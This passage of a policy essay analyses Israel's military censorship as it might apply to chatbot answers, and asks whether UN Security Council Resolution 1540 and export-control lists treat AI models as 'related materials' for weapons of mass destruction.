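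Israel also has a military censor, whose powers come from emergency regulations that the British issued in 1945. Journalists must submit articles on specified security subjects to the censor before publication. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled that the censor may ban an article only if it would almost certainly cause real harm to security. Israeli journalists discuss the country's nuclear weapons by attributing the information to foreign reports. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that the censor's unit is busier than ever, and that news outlets are not supposed to reveal that it has censored them. Gideon Levy, a *Haaretz* columnist, told the magazine that journalists' self-censorship does more than the censor to promote the government's line.

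In 2016 the censor tried to extend the system beyond newspapers by asking dozens of bloggers and owners of Facebook pages to submit posts on security matters in advance. There is no public record of it applying the rules to a chatbot's answers. A journalist who wanted to print such an answer would have to submit it like any other text on the subject. But officers cannot read a model's answers in advance, because the model writes them when users ask, and they could not learn the answers by reading its weights. In practice, they could at most tell an Israeli company to block certain topics. If the ban on revealing censorship applied too, users could not distinguish the censor's blocks from the company's own safety rules. None of this would affect a foreign open-weight model running on a computer in Tel Aviv.

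### What Resolution 1540 requires of every state

The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)* on 28 April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession. It binds all UN members, including India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The resolution requires states to refrain from "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also have effective laws against such attempts and against assisting them, and must control weapons and related materials at home and at their borders.

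The ban on support covers teaching a terrorist group to build a bomb, which the assistance clause of Article I normally does not. If a state laboratory in India, Pakistan or Israel published a model knowing that a particular group would use it to build a weapon, there would be a strong case that the release was forbidden support. The resolution does not specify what the state must know, so the dispute over knowledge and purpose under Article I would arise here too.

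The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". This covers terrorists, smugglers and an AI company acting on its own. A state therefore needs laws that would punish a company for knowingly helping a terrorist group with a bomb, but it does not have to ban general-purpose models.

### Whether "related materials" include a model

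The duty to control exports covers weapons, their means of delivery and "related materials". The UN Security Council defined related materials as "materials, equipment and technology" that could be used to design, develop, produce or use the weapons, so the term includes more than physical objects. The items must also fall under relevant treaties or arrangements, or appear on national control lists.

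The Nuclear Suppliers Group counts technical data and training for listed equipment as technology, so instructions for making a listed centrifuge part are clearly related materials. The Group's rules exclude public-domain information and basic science, and its lists do not cover complete bomb designs. A state's duty to punish people who help terrorists would still cover someone who gave them a bomb design.

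It is less clear whether software counts as related material. The definition does not mention software, and export-control lists usually treat software and technology as separate categories, which supports leaving it out. But the resolution would achieve little if a smuggler could legally send a centrifuge-control program and not the manual explaining it. India's definition, which counts information embodied in software as technology, is more sensible. Under it, a model fine-tuned on confidential enrichment data would be related material, though an ordinary chatbot would not.

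A government could change that by putting models on its own control list. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 would have listed the weights of the most capable closed models, and China's October 2026 draft would list large models, including new open releases. A listed model that could help design a weapon would meet the literal definition. The definition does not specify whose list counts, but it would be odd if China could oblige Pakistan to control a model by listing it. The better reading is that each state must enforce its own list, which leaves India, Pakistan and Israel free to decide whether to include models.

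The resolution is mainly about terrorists, but its export-control duty also applies to sales to governments. According to an analysis from Chatham House, a London research institute, states must have controls on weapons and related materials whether the recipient is a private group or another state. Pakistan must therefore have a system for controlling the sale of centrifuge technology to a foreign government. However, the resolution does not forbid Pakistan to approve the sale, whereas Article I would forbid China to approve it if Chinese officials knew the technology was for a non-nuclear-weapon state's bomb programme.
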